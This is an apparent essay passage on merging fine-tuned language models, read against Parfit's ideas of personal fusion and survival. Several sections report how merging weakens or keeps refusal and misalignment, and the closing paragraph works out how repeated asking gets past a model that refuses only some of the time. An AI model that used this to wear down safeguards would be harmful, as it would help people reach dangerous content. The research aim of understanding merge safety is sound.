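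Pairs of parents that disagreed more tended to have a larger merge penalty, with a rank correlation of 0.45 (1 would mean identical ordering). Counting only confident disagreements barely changed the correlation (0.46). Neither the distance between the parents' deltas nor their cosine had a detectable link with the penalty. This suggests that the parents' answers predict the penalty better than their weights do, but with only 39 pairs, the differences between these predictors were not statistically significant.

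The cosine's correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.03 when Gilestro added pairs that shared prompts without conflicting. The cosine had looked like the best predictor in the first set of pairs, but there the parents that shared prompts also had conflicting conventions, and shared prompts raise the cosine.

Part of the link between disagreement and the penalty follows from the definitions. Suppose half of a test consists of ambiguous sorting questions, and the only accepted answer is an ascending list for half of those and a descending list for the rest. A merged model that always sorted perfectly in ascending order would still lose a quarter of the marks, because no model can give both answers to the same prompt. Gilestro makes the same point in general terms. A penalty therefore doesn't prove that the merge broke down, since a model that behaved just like one parent would also have one.

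Tasks with exact answers may also make conflict look worse than it is for dispositions. A list sorted halfway between ascending and descending is wrong, but a lukewarm film review is still a valid review. When opposed dispositions have a sensible middle, a merged model could adopt it.

### How two working parents can average to nothing

Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming signals by its weights and then applies a nonlinear step, such as setting negative signals to zero. Because signals pass through many layers, the layers' weights multiply one another, so a merge that combines half of each parent's weight change does not necessarily show half of each parent's behaviour.

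The smallest example has two layers with one weight each. The input is +1 for a good film and −1 for a bad one. The network multiplies the input by the first weight and then by the second, and a positive output is a favourable review. The base model praises good films and pans bad ones. Two copies then learn to do the opposite, A by reversing the first weight and B by reversing the second:

| Network | First weight | Second weight | Good film | Bad film |
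|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Parent A | −1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Parent B | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average of the parents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both deltas added to the base model | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The parents agree about every film, but their average outputs 0 for all of them, so it no longer distinguishes good films from bad ones. Adding both deltas at full strength reverses the sign twice, which restores the base model's reviews. Counting the parents' disagreements before merging would not predict either result, because they have none.

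Multiplying out the averaged weights shows what went wrong. Write A₁ and A₂ for parent A's two weights and B₁ and B₂ for parent B's. The averaged network multiplies its input by

¼(A₁A₂ + B₁B₂ + A₁B₂ + B₁A₂).

The first two terms are the parents' own behaviour, each at a quarter strength. The other two come from hybrids that combine one parent's first layer with the other's second. If the parents are similar, the hybrids behave much like them and the average works. Here the hybrids do the opposite of the parents, so the four terms cancel.

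Copies of a large base model should rarely reach this extreme, because fine-tuning usually changes their weights so little that the hybrids stay close to the parents. But averaging the thin matrices of LoRA adapters before multiplying them can cause the same failure, however small the deltas are. For example, if one adapter's thin matrices are the other's with every sign reversed, both adapters produce the same delta. Averaging the deltas preserves it, but averaging the thin matrices first gives zero.

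The nonlinear steps add thresholds. Suppose training raises a signal from 0 to 0.9, and a neuron in the next layer passes on only the amount above 0.5. In the parent copy, that neuron outputs 0.4. If merging halves the change, the signal reaches only 0.45 and the neuron outputs nothing. Something like this could explain why an even merge with a harmless partner removed almost all the misaligned answers, though nobody has traced that result to particular neurons.

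### Does long training break a merge by itself?

Gilestro argues that merges break down because of conflict between the copies, not the distance between them. In one test, pairs of language-model specialists trained on separate tasks for 1 to 12 passes through their data. Longer training raised the merged model's accuracy on the parents' tasks from 0.76 to 0.95. In a test with image classifiers, each parent had forgotten the classes that only the other one trained on and scored about 0.50 alone, but the model made by averaging them scored 0.955.

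Other researchers have found that long training can make copies harder to combine. Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024), in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, trained one copy of GPT-2 on mathematics and another on code, then tested combinations of them on problems that need both. They combined the copies by averaging the outputs of matching layers while the model ran, which is close to averaging weights but not the same. More training of the copies improved the combination at first, but after a certain point it made the combination worse, even though each copy was still improving at its own subject. By then, the copies' internal signals had become less alike.

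Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, found a similar rise and fall with image classifiers. In their theory, more training steps reduce the merged model's error on the parents' training data but widen the gap between that error and its error on new examples. Past some point, the widening gap outweighs the reduction in training error.

Differences between the tests may explain some of the disagreement. Gilestro's language models only had to stay able to do each parent's separate tasks, while the GPT-2 copies had to combine their skills within one problem.

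One of Gilestro's experiments also suggests that conflict isn't the only cause of breakdown. Three lines of models started from one base model, and each line learned a new skill in every generation for six generations. When each line also averaged its adapter with another line's in every generation, accuracy collapsed from 0.65 to 0.27, while lines that never merged reached 0.80. Two of the six skills had clashing conventions, one requiring "yes" or "no" and the other "1" or "2", so Gilestro repeated the experiment with that pair taught either in the first two generations or in the last two. Accuracy collapsed both times, and when the clashing pair came last, the collapse began in the fourth generation, before the pair was introduced. Gilestro nevertheless states in the discussion that conflicting conventions broke merging "every time". Repeated merging can evidently fail for some other reason,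 but the experiment can't show whether the cause is the age of the adapters or the number of skills they hold, because the two rose together.

Networks that are not copies show a different pattern when merged. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from different random starting weights, so the networks had no common base model. The networks learned the same task, so they did not conflict. The researchers reordered the neurons of one network to match the other and then interpolated between the two. Accuracy rose slightly when either network had a share of about 10%, then fell toward the midpoint. For the widest of the fully trained networks in the main experiment, the average gain was only about 0.18 percentage points. Interpolating toward random weights at the same distance gave no gain, so something about the other trained network must have helped.

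When true copies are merged, a score can peak much closer to the middle of the mixing range, as Gemma's score for hazardous knowledge did when Hu and colleagues merged the chat model with its pretrained version. Peaks like these are a reason to test several mixing weights, because a good or bad result at one weight may not hold at the others.

### Averaging, TIES and routing

Routing is an alternative to averaging conflicting parent models. It keeps every parent intact and sends each question to one of them, which avoids interference in the weights. It needs storage for all the parents and a way to choose between them.

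Gilestro compared routing with merging on three specialists trained for different kinds of task. On deliberately hard tasks with a model of 7 billion weights, routing scored 0.50, while plain averaging only matched the best single specialist, at 0.41. With a smaller model from another developer, routing scored 0.33 and averaging 0.17. On easy tasks with a model of half a billion weights, a merge of the three adapters beat the best specialist, 0.65 to 0.59. Plain averaging and TIES did not differ reliably on those tasks, although TIES had kept less of the harm in merges with a misaligned parent.

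Pari and colleagues also found that routing beat fixed averaging. They trained a small router to weight the two specialists' outputs word by word, and performance improved further when each layer had its own router. The gains levelled off once the router could also choose among different layers, perhaps because distant layers represent the same input too differently to combine.

Elaborate merge rules have a mixed record when the models being merged overlap or conflict. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit et al.) tested merges of varied public fine-tunes of the same base models. Only task arithmetic, which adds together the weight changes from fine-tuning, reliably improved performance. Rules designed to reduce interference between the merged models usually gave no notable improvement over the base model.

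This doesn't show that routing would settle a conflict between dispositions. Gilestro's router could match each kind of task to its specialist, but a request to "sort this list" doesn't indicate which convention the user wants, so a router would have to guess or ask. If one parent refuses dangerous requests and the other complies, the router's choice alone determines whether the system complies. Routing would also leave the harmful parent unchanged, whereas averaging might have weakened its harmful disposition.

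### Repetitive text behind a good average

Merging can cause text degeneration on a few prompts even when overall performance seems to improve. Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, which tested sixteen models of 7 to 70 billion weights that had gone through different kinds of post-training. They aimed to fit a model to varied human preferences, as rewarded soups do. They merged with task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE followed by TIES, both interpolating between models and extrapolating beyond them.

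*DharmaOCR* (2026) defines text degeneration as a model's tendency to write repetitive or generic text or get trapped in a loop. In the worst case, a single word or phrase becomes so probable at every step that the model repeats it indefinitely. Researchers already knew that extrapolation carried a similar risk, because perplexity rose sharply when they pushed a trait too far past either parent. Degeneration across models this large is more worrying because developers use merges like these in practice.

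A good average score can hide the fact that a merged model gets stuck on some prompts. Suppose the original model's answers average 7 out of 10. If the merged model's answers score 8 on 95% of prompts and 1 on the 5% where it gets stuck, the average rises to 7.65. Multiple-choice tests can miss the problem completely because they don't require the model to write at length.

When a merged model gets stuck repeating itself, the merge isn't always the cause. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* showed that ordinary models also write bland, incoherent or repetitive text when the software searches for the most probable continuation instead of drawing words at random. To isolate the effect of merging, a tester has to use the same word-selection method for the parents and the merged model, then compare their worst answers as well as their average ones.

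### Unstable answers or lost skill?

A merge of conflicting dispositions could break down in two ways. The merged model might be an unstable mixture of its parents, switching between their habits from one answer to the next. Or it might lose the skill that both habits depend on and match neither parent.

Gilestro's sorting experiment comes closest to distinguishing a merged model that switches between its parents' conventions from one that has lost the skill. When the parents' conventions conflicted fully, the merged model scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in the three training runs, while the parents scored 0.23 to 0.25. The interpretation depends on how the models were scored. If each parent was scored only on its own convention, a merged model that switched at random would score about 0.12 on either one, and only the first run fell clearly below that. If the scores are averages over both conventions,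 such a model would score about 0.24, so the merged model had lost much of the skill in all three runs.

The image classifiers give clearer evidence of lost skill. As the share of classes with conflicting labels grew, the merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03. A network that gave either parent's label for each image would score about 0.5 averaged over the two sets of labels, and random guessing among ten classes would score about 0.1. A score of 0.03 suggests that the merged network consistently chose labels that neither parent would have chosen. If both parents had replaced the base network's label for a class, returning to that label would also count as an error, so some of the apparent breakdown could be the parents' changes cancelling out.

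Asking each question repeatedly and counting the answers that follow A's convention, B's convention or neither would distinguish these cases. None of the merging experiments on conflicting copies reports such a count, so the evidence for unstable dispositions in merged models is still weak.

Outside these artificial tasks, a merge can damage a disposition and a skill together. Roy and colleagues published transcripts of a safety specialist, a general specialist and an ordinary merge of the two responding to the same prompts. The merge often gave away technical hints in response to harmful prompts and did worse on ordinary tasks. The researchers chose the transcripts as illustrations, so they don't show how often merges fail this way.

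A merge can also lose one of two safety skills and keep the other. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging: When Refusal Overwrites Recognition*, Choudhary, Rocha and colleagues (2026) merged two copies of a small Gemma chat model, one trained to classify how harmful a request is and the other to refuse requests that try to get around safety training. They used plain averaging, SLERP, TIES, and DARE followed by TIES. Merging preserved refusal but damaged the ability to classify harm. The copies may have conflicted in the same way as those that sorted lists in opposite directions, because one had learned to respond to a harmful request with a label and the other with a refusal, even though developers would normally think of these skills as complementary.

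## Does a merged network do what Parfit expected of two fused people?

Parfit used an imagined fusion of two people to make a point about survival. He had to decide what would happen to their conflicting desires, and his answer is definite enough to compare with what merged models do.

### One person wakes up

In *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit describes the physical side of fusion. Two people come together, their bodies grow into one while they are unconscious, and one person wakes up.

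The psychological side is harder. The person who wakes up seems to remember both lives, but Parfit avoids calling this memory, because we normally say that people remember only their own experiences, and it is doubtful whether this person is either of the originals. He uses a wider notion, quasi-memory or q-memory. Someone q-remembers an experience if they seem to remember it, somebody had it, and the apparent memory depends on the experience in the way an ordinary memory would. Similarly, one person can q-intend an action that another person will carry out. The fused person can keep every q-memory from both lives.

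Characters, desires and intentions can't all survive, because any two people will differ. Parfit suggests that

- compatible ones can coexist in the fused person,
- incompatible ones of equal strength can cancel out, and
- when incompatible ones differ in strength, the stronger "can be made weaker".

In Parfit's example of compatible traits, one person likes the architect Palladio and intends to visit Venice, while the other likes the painter Giotto and intends to visit Padua. The fused person will have both tastes and both intentions. In his example of conflict, one person hates red hair and always votes Labour, while the other loves red hair and always votes Conservative. The fused person will be indifferent to red hair and will be a floating voter, someone who isn't loyal to any party.

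Parfit (1984) retells the story in *Reasons and Persons*, now saying that opposed traits "would" cancel, where earlier he said they "can". This time a Wagner-loving Socialist and a Wagner-hating Conservative fuse into "a tone-deaf floating voter". Parfit adds that the effects might be as predictable as the laws of dominant and recessive genes. The comparison holds only for predictability, because a dominant gene typically masks a recessive one without being weakened.

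Parfit's examples of conflict all involve equally strong desires, so he never illustrates what happens when one is stronger, and he doesn't say how much the stronger desire weakens. But if equally strong opposed desires cancel out, nearly equal ones should almost cancel out, and the natural reading is subtraction. A desire of strength 3 and an opposed desire of strength 1 would leave a desire of strength 2.

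### Survival by degrees

Parfit argued against the belief that any future person either is me or isn't, and that everything important about my survival depends on the answer. His main case is division. Surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a new body, and both resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. If only one transplant had succeeded, most of us would agree that he had survived, since people have lived on with half their brains destroyed. It would be strange if the success of the other transplant killed him. Yet he can't be identical to two different people. Parfit concludes that the psychological relations that normally come with identity are what matters in survival, rather than identity itself.

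Parfit distinguishes two psychological relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, an intention and the action that fulfils it, or two expressions of one lasting trait. Psychological continuity needs only an overlapping chain of such links. A woman of eighty may have few direct links to the girl she was at eight and still be psychologically continuous with her.

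Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit argues that we care about it. Suppose you knew that two days from now you would remember nothing that happened before tomorrow. Your memory would still be continuous, but most people would deeply regret the loss. In 1971 Parfit suggested that connectedness matters more than continuity. By 1984 he assumed only that both matter and that neither matters more.

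Fusion is Parfit's example of partial survival, because the fused person keeps some of each original's traits and loses others. He admits that seeing fusion as death is less absurd than seeing division as death, because the two people who result from a division are just like the original, while a fused person is not wholly like either of the two who fused. But he points out that people willingly undergo treatments that change their character and desires, and says only the "very self-satisfied" would think of such changes as death. He also argues that people about to fuse have as much control over what the fused person will do as an engaged couple has over what they will do once married. People could choose their fusion partners carefully, perhaps after a "trial fusion".

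In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit rejects the view that half the usual connectedness is half as good as ordinary survival. How good the outcome is for someone also depends on what they think of the features that survive. Someone who lost their laziness, fear of flying and nicotine addiction would be less connected to their earlier self, but would probably be glad. But if only Wagner and the struggle for socialism gave someone's life meaning, fusing with a Wagner-hating Conservative could be nearly as bad as death for them.

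### Gillett's doubt

The philosopher Grant Gillett objected that some of Parfit's imaginary cases, especially fusion, are hard to imagine. In *A Response* (1987), Parfit agreed that fusion "raises many doubts" and said this was why he had discussed it only briefly. He also conceded that our concepts rely on many natural facts and may not apply if we imagine those facts away. But he used imaginary cases to find out what people believe about their own survival, and for this he preferred teletransportation, which most people find easy to picture. In that case, a machine destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere.

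This is more a concession than a reply. It does little harm to Parfit's claim that survival comes in degrees, which he can also support from ordinary lives, where memories fade and characters change. But his rules for combining traits have no such support. They describe what would happen in a case he agreed was doubtful, and he proposes no mechanism that would make them true. Merged networks avoid this problem because we can make them and see what they do, although their behaviour can't show that human fusion makes sense.

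### Lewis's overlapping persons

The philosopher David Lewis agreed with Parfit that psychological connections matter in survival, but he wanted to keep the common-sense view that identity matters too. He treated a person as a series of brief stages. Every stage in the series has to be psychologically related to every other, and the series can't be part of a longer one of the same kind.

In the case of the two voters, the stages after fusion connect back to both the Labour voter's earlier life and the Conservative's, but those earlier lives don't connect to each other. No single series can therefore contain all the stages, so there are two series with the same ending. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, compares Lewis's account of division to two roads that share a stretch and then fork, and notes that Lewis handles fusion similarly. On this view, both people survive the fusion and share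 a body and a mind from then on.

Lewis's account preserves both people but not their political disagreement. In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), he argues that a shared stage "does the thinking for both" people and can't want one thing for one of them and something else for the other. He was writing about division, but the point also applies to fusion. The fused voter can't hope for a Labour victory on behalf of one person and a Conservative victory on behalf of the other, so something like Parfit's rules would still have to settle how that voter now votes.

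In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), Parfit objected that Lewis had not reconciled the two views. Suppose one of the two people dies soon after a division and the other lives for years. Before the division they share every stage, so the one who will die early has a present stage connected to stages far in the future. But those stages belong to the other person. "Isn't this the wrong person?" Parfit asks. Lewis replied that people who share a mind can't each wish for their own survival. At most, they can share a wish that at least one of them survives, and that wish comes true.

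People about to fuse don't have this problem, since they have separate minds and wishes until the fusion. They face a different one because connectedness comes in degrees. If the fused person kept almost nothing of the Labour voter, the connection might be too weak to count, and the Labour voter's life would have ended at the fusion. A slight change in how much survived could then change the number of people from two to one, and Parfit thought this kind of all-or-nothing difference could not matter much.

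*Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* also points out a moral oddity, using a pie cut into six slices. Anyone's first slice gives 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before. If one body holds two people and we count enjoyment per person, a second slice for that body is worth 2 × 16 = 32, as much as a first slice for someone who has had none. If three people had fused, their second slice would be worth 48, so it would go to them instead of to someone who has had none.

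### Attitudes that depend on one another

Parfit combines traits one at a time, but beliefs and desires depend on each other, a view philosophers call holism. A woman may vote Labour because of what she believes about taxes, trade unions and her father's pension. If fusion cancelled her loyalty but left those beliefs alone, she would soon have reasons to vote Labour again. If it cancelled the beliefs too, it would weaken everything else that depends on them. Whether two desires are compatible also depends on circumstances. The trips to Venice and Padua are compatible for someone with a free week, but not if both must happen on the same afternoon.

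Parfit discusses a similar worry in a footnote. A man about to divide feels torn between duty and desire, and hopes to escape the conflict by intending to do his duty as one of the resulting people and follow his desire as the other. Parfit says this won't work, because the one assigned to duty would inherit the whole dilemma.

A defender of the rules could apply them to whole outlooks, such as socialism and conservatism, instead of single attitudes. But outlooks overlap, and nobody could say in advance where one ends, so the results of fusion would not be as predictable as Parfit hoped. Parfit's argument about survival seems to need only that fusion preserves some traits and loses others, whichever they turn out to be. This gives us no reason to believe that the rules predict which traits survive.

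The objection is even stronger for networks. Merging combines weights, not individual attitudes or groups of them, and one weight can affect many kinds of behaviour.

### Traits that don't compete

Parfit's rules can be written as arithmetic and compared with the merge rules. Suppose that fine-tuning moved parent A by +3 along some direction in the weights, and that parent B moved by a different amount in the same direction. For TIES, assume that both parents' changes survive trimming:

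| A's change | B's change | Parfit's rules | Adding the deltas | Averaging | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0 | +3 | +3 | +1.5 | +3 |
| +3 | −1 | More than 0, less than +3 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| +3 | −2.9 | Close to 0 | +0.1 | +0.05 | +3 |

In every row, adding the deltas gives the result Parfit expected. Averaging does so when the parents conflict, but it halves a trait that only one parent has. TIES keeps that trait whole, as he expected, but it also keeps A's change whole when B's was almost as large in the opposite direction, where he expected it to be weakened.

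Merged networks best fit Parfit's expectation when the parents learned unrelated things and the merge added their deltas. Merged pairs of image classifiers kept nearly all of their accuracy, and Thakkar and colleagues' medical merge kept both the specialist's knowledge and the chat model's refusals. These are the nearest counterparts to Parfit's lovers of Palladio and Giotto. But traits that look compatible can interfere. Five personality deltas disturbed one another when Sun and colleagues added them, and Choudhary and colleagues' merged model still refused harmful requests but became worse at classifying them. Merging can fail even when the parents agree. In the two-weight film reviewer, both parents gave the same verdict on every film, but their average gave no verdict at all.

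Parfit doesn't discuss what happens when someone who loves red hair fuses with someone who has never thought about hair colour, but presumably the love would survive. Averaging two networks, however, weakens a trait that only one of them has, even if the other has learned nothing that opposes it. When Zhou and Rodolà diluted a harmful adapter with a random one, which had no learned disposition, the harm faded at least as much as it did with a real harmless adapter.

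### Opposed traits

When two deltas are exact opposites, merging them evenly restores the base model, which may have strong tendencies of its own. Llama is already agreeable, so if its high-agreeableness and low-agreeableness deltas cancelled perfectly, the merged model would be agreeable rather than indifferent. Parfit's voters have no common starting point to return to, so their opposing views can only cancel to indifference.

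Opposing attitudes cancel differently in Parfit's two examples. The person who is indifferent to red hair can still see it. The person produced by fusing a lover and a hater of Wagner is tone-deaf. Parfit was surely joking, but taken literally, this person has lost the ear for music that both attitudes depended on. Something similar may have happened when copies trained to sort lists in opposite directions were merged, since in at least one training run the merged network could hardly sort at all.

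Equal and opposed motives can also both persist. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Parfit on Personal Identity*, a philosophy course handout, says that a fused person can't be both an optimist and a pessimist, or intend both to go shopping and not to go. This is convincing for intentions, because anyone who intends both must fail at one. But people often want incompatible things and stay torn between them, like the man in Parfit's footnote, whose duty and desire did not cancel out and leave him indifferent. The steered model that offered to "both appreciate and challenge" a colleague's criticism may be a crude version of this.

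To test what happens when the strengths differ, we need to measure strength before the merge. Otherwise we could call whichever trait prevailed the stronger one, and the rule could never fail. One measure is the size of the change in the weights. Another is the odds that a parent will behave in a certain way. If averaging the weights roughly averages the logarithms of those odds, an even merge behaves much as Parfit expected. Equally firm dispositions cancel, and when one is firmer, it survives in a weaker form. For example, if A refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and B complies only nine times in ten, the merged model's odds of refusing are the square root of 999 × 1/9, or about 10.5 to 1, so it refuses about 91% of the time.

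Merges of a firmly safe Llama with a less safe partner roughly fitted this estimate. The Mistral merges did not, and neither did the merges with harmful adapters, whose misalignment seemed to collapse past a threshold. Parfit's rules don't include such a threshold. At an even mix, the harmless disposition prevailed without becoming noticeably weaker.

### How does a floating voter vote?

Parfit presents the floating voter as a case of cancellation, but the phrase could describe two different people. One has mild opinions about both parties, and something small, such as a likeable candidate, decides each vote. The other passionately supports Labour at one election and the Conservatives at the next. If equal loyalties cancel, Parfit should mean the first. But either person might vote Labour five times and Conservative five times over ten elections, because nobody can cast a vote that is half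 Labour and half Conservative.

The hair example is clearer because feelings about hair come in degrees. Indifference to red hair lies between loving it and hating it, and is different from alternating between the two.

A person's attitude can be a compromise while their actions are a mixture, and the same could be true of a merged model. If testers only ask a model to choose between two options, it will look like a mixture even if its leanings are perfectly balanced. Safety tests with only two labels have this limitation.

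A tester could tell the two kinds of floating voter apart by asking for ratings as well as votes. The tester would merge a copy trained to support Labour with one trained to support the Conservatives. In many separate conversations, they would ask the merged model which party it would choose and then ask it to rate both from 0 to 10. A lukewarm model would split its votes evenly but rate both parties at about 5 every time. A model that switched between partisan positions would also split its votes, but it would rate the parties near 9 and 1 in some conversations and near 1 and 9 in others, in line with the vote it had just given. A language model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, so asking for the rating first in half of the conversations would help show whether the vote was shaping the rating.

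The cause of the floating could also differ in a model. A human floating voter usually has a reason for each choice, such as a new tax or a scandal, but a merged model's choice might depend on the wording of the question or on the random draw that picked its first word.

### How merging differs from fusion

Parfit's two people are strangers, while the parents of a merge are usually copies of one base model, so another of his cases is a closer comparison. He imagines that near the end of a maths exam he sees two ways to solve the last problem. He divides his mind, works on one calculation with each half, then reunites his mind and writes out the better result, remembering both calculations. He also describes beings that fuse every autumn and divide every spring. Copying a base model, training the copies separately and merging them follows the same pattern, but in the exam case the two halves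 of his mind are apart for only a few minutes and have no reason to disagree.

Networks trained separately from scratch are the real counterparts of Parfit's strangers, and simply averaging their weights tends to fail, as Rofin and colleagues found with DistilGPT-2.

The developer also decides how much of each parent goes into the merge. In Parfit's case, the outcome depends only on how strongly each person holds a desire, but a developer can favour the parent with the milder disposition by giving it a mixing weight of 0.7. Developers do run something like trial fusions when they build many merges and keep the best one. But Parfit's couple would use the trial to protect what they care about, whereas a developer uses it to get a useful model, and neither parent has any part in the choice. Developers can also give a parent a negative share by subtracting its delta, which has no equivalent in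 Parfit's case.

After a merge, the developer still has both parent models' files and can run them. In Parfit's fusion, neither original person remains separate, so it makes sense to ask whether fusion is a kind of death. If a parent model is still running separately, it matters little whether it also survives in the merged model. The question matters more if people delete the parents or stop using them.

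A fused person could also think about the conflict. They would remember why one of the original two people voted Labour and why the other didn't, and over the following months they might decide that one side had the better arguments. Averaging weights includes no such step, but neither does Parfit's fusion itself, because the two people are unconscious while their bodies join and his rules describe only the state in which the fused person wakes up. After waking, a person who resolves the conflict usually stays changed. A merged model can compare both sides in a written answer, but its weights stay the same, so it starts the next conversation with the conflict unresolved unless someone trains it further.

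### What remains of a parent's values

If a value is just a disposition to favour some outcomes over others in many situations, we can ask whether a parent network's values survive a merge without deciding whether networks are persons. Parfit's account of connectedness is useful here if we count the right connections.

Almost everything a parent model can do will survive merging, including its grammar, general knowledge and ability to follow a conversation, but most of that came from the base model. Parfit faced the same problem with his imaginary people who reproduce by dividing. The fiftieth in line would still share the first one's ability to speak and swim, so he counted only distinctive connections, the features that set the first person apart from everyone else in the community. A parent model's distinctive features are the ones that fine-tuning added.

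A q-memory has to depend on the original experience. By the same standard, a merged model inherits a value from a parent only if that parent's training helps to cause the behaviour, so similar behaviour isn't enough either. If a merge of a harmless copy and a harmful one behaves well because averaging weakened the harmful training and let the base model's habits return, the harmless copy's values haven't survived in this sense, since the good behaviour came from the base model. The random adapter's effect suggests that this happened in Zhou and Rodolà's merge.

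The distinction between continuity and connectedness matters when people merge models that are themselves merges. If someone averages a model equally with an unrelated one, then averages the result with another, and so on, the first model's delta keeps half its strength after one merge and about a thousandth after ten. Each merged model may closely resemble the one before, and an unbroken chain leads back to the first, but hardly anything distinctive about the first model remains in the last. The same would happen to the beings that fuse every autumn. Parfit notes that after enough seasons, everyone alive could be a descendant of everyone who had lived before a certain date, so we would learn very little from knowing that someone was a descendant.

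Parfit also points out that connections between the parts of a life can vary in both strength and number. A parent model's value could therefore half survive in two ways. The merged model could act on the value in half of its answers and ignore it in the rest (a mixture), or act on it in every answer but at half strength (a compromise). Parfit doesn't say how to weigh these against each other, and his remark that half the connectedness need not be half as good suggests that no general answer exists.

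The difference would be small for some values. A model that is very polite half the time may be about as pleasant to use as one that is always fairly polite. The difference could be large for a value such as never helping with dangerous requests. If a merged model refuses a request half the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks five times has a 97% chance of getting an answer. A model that always gives a partial answer would reveal less to someone who keeps asking, as long as it leaves out the same dangerous details every time.
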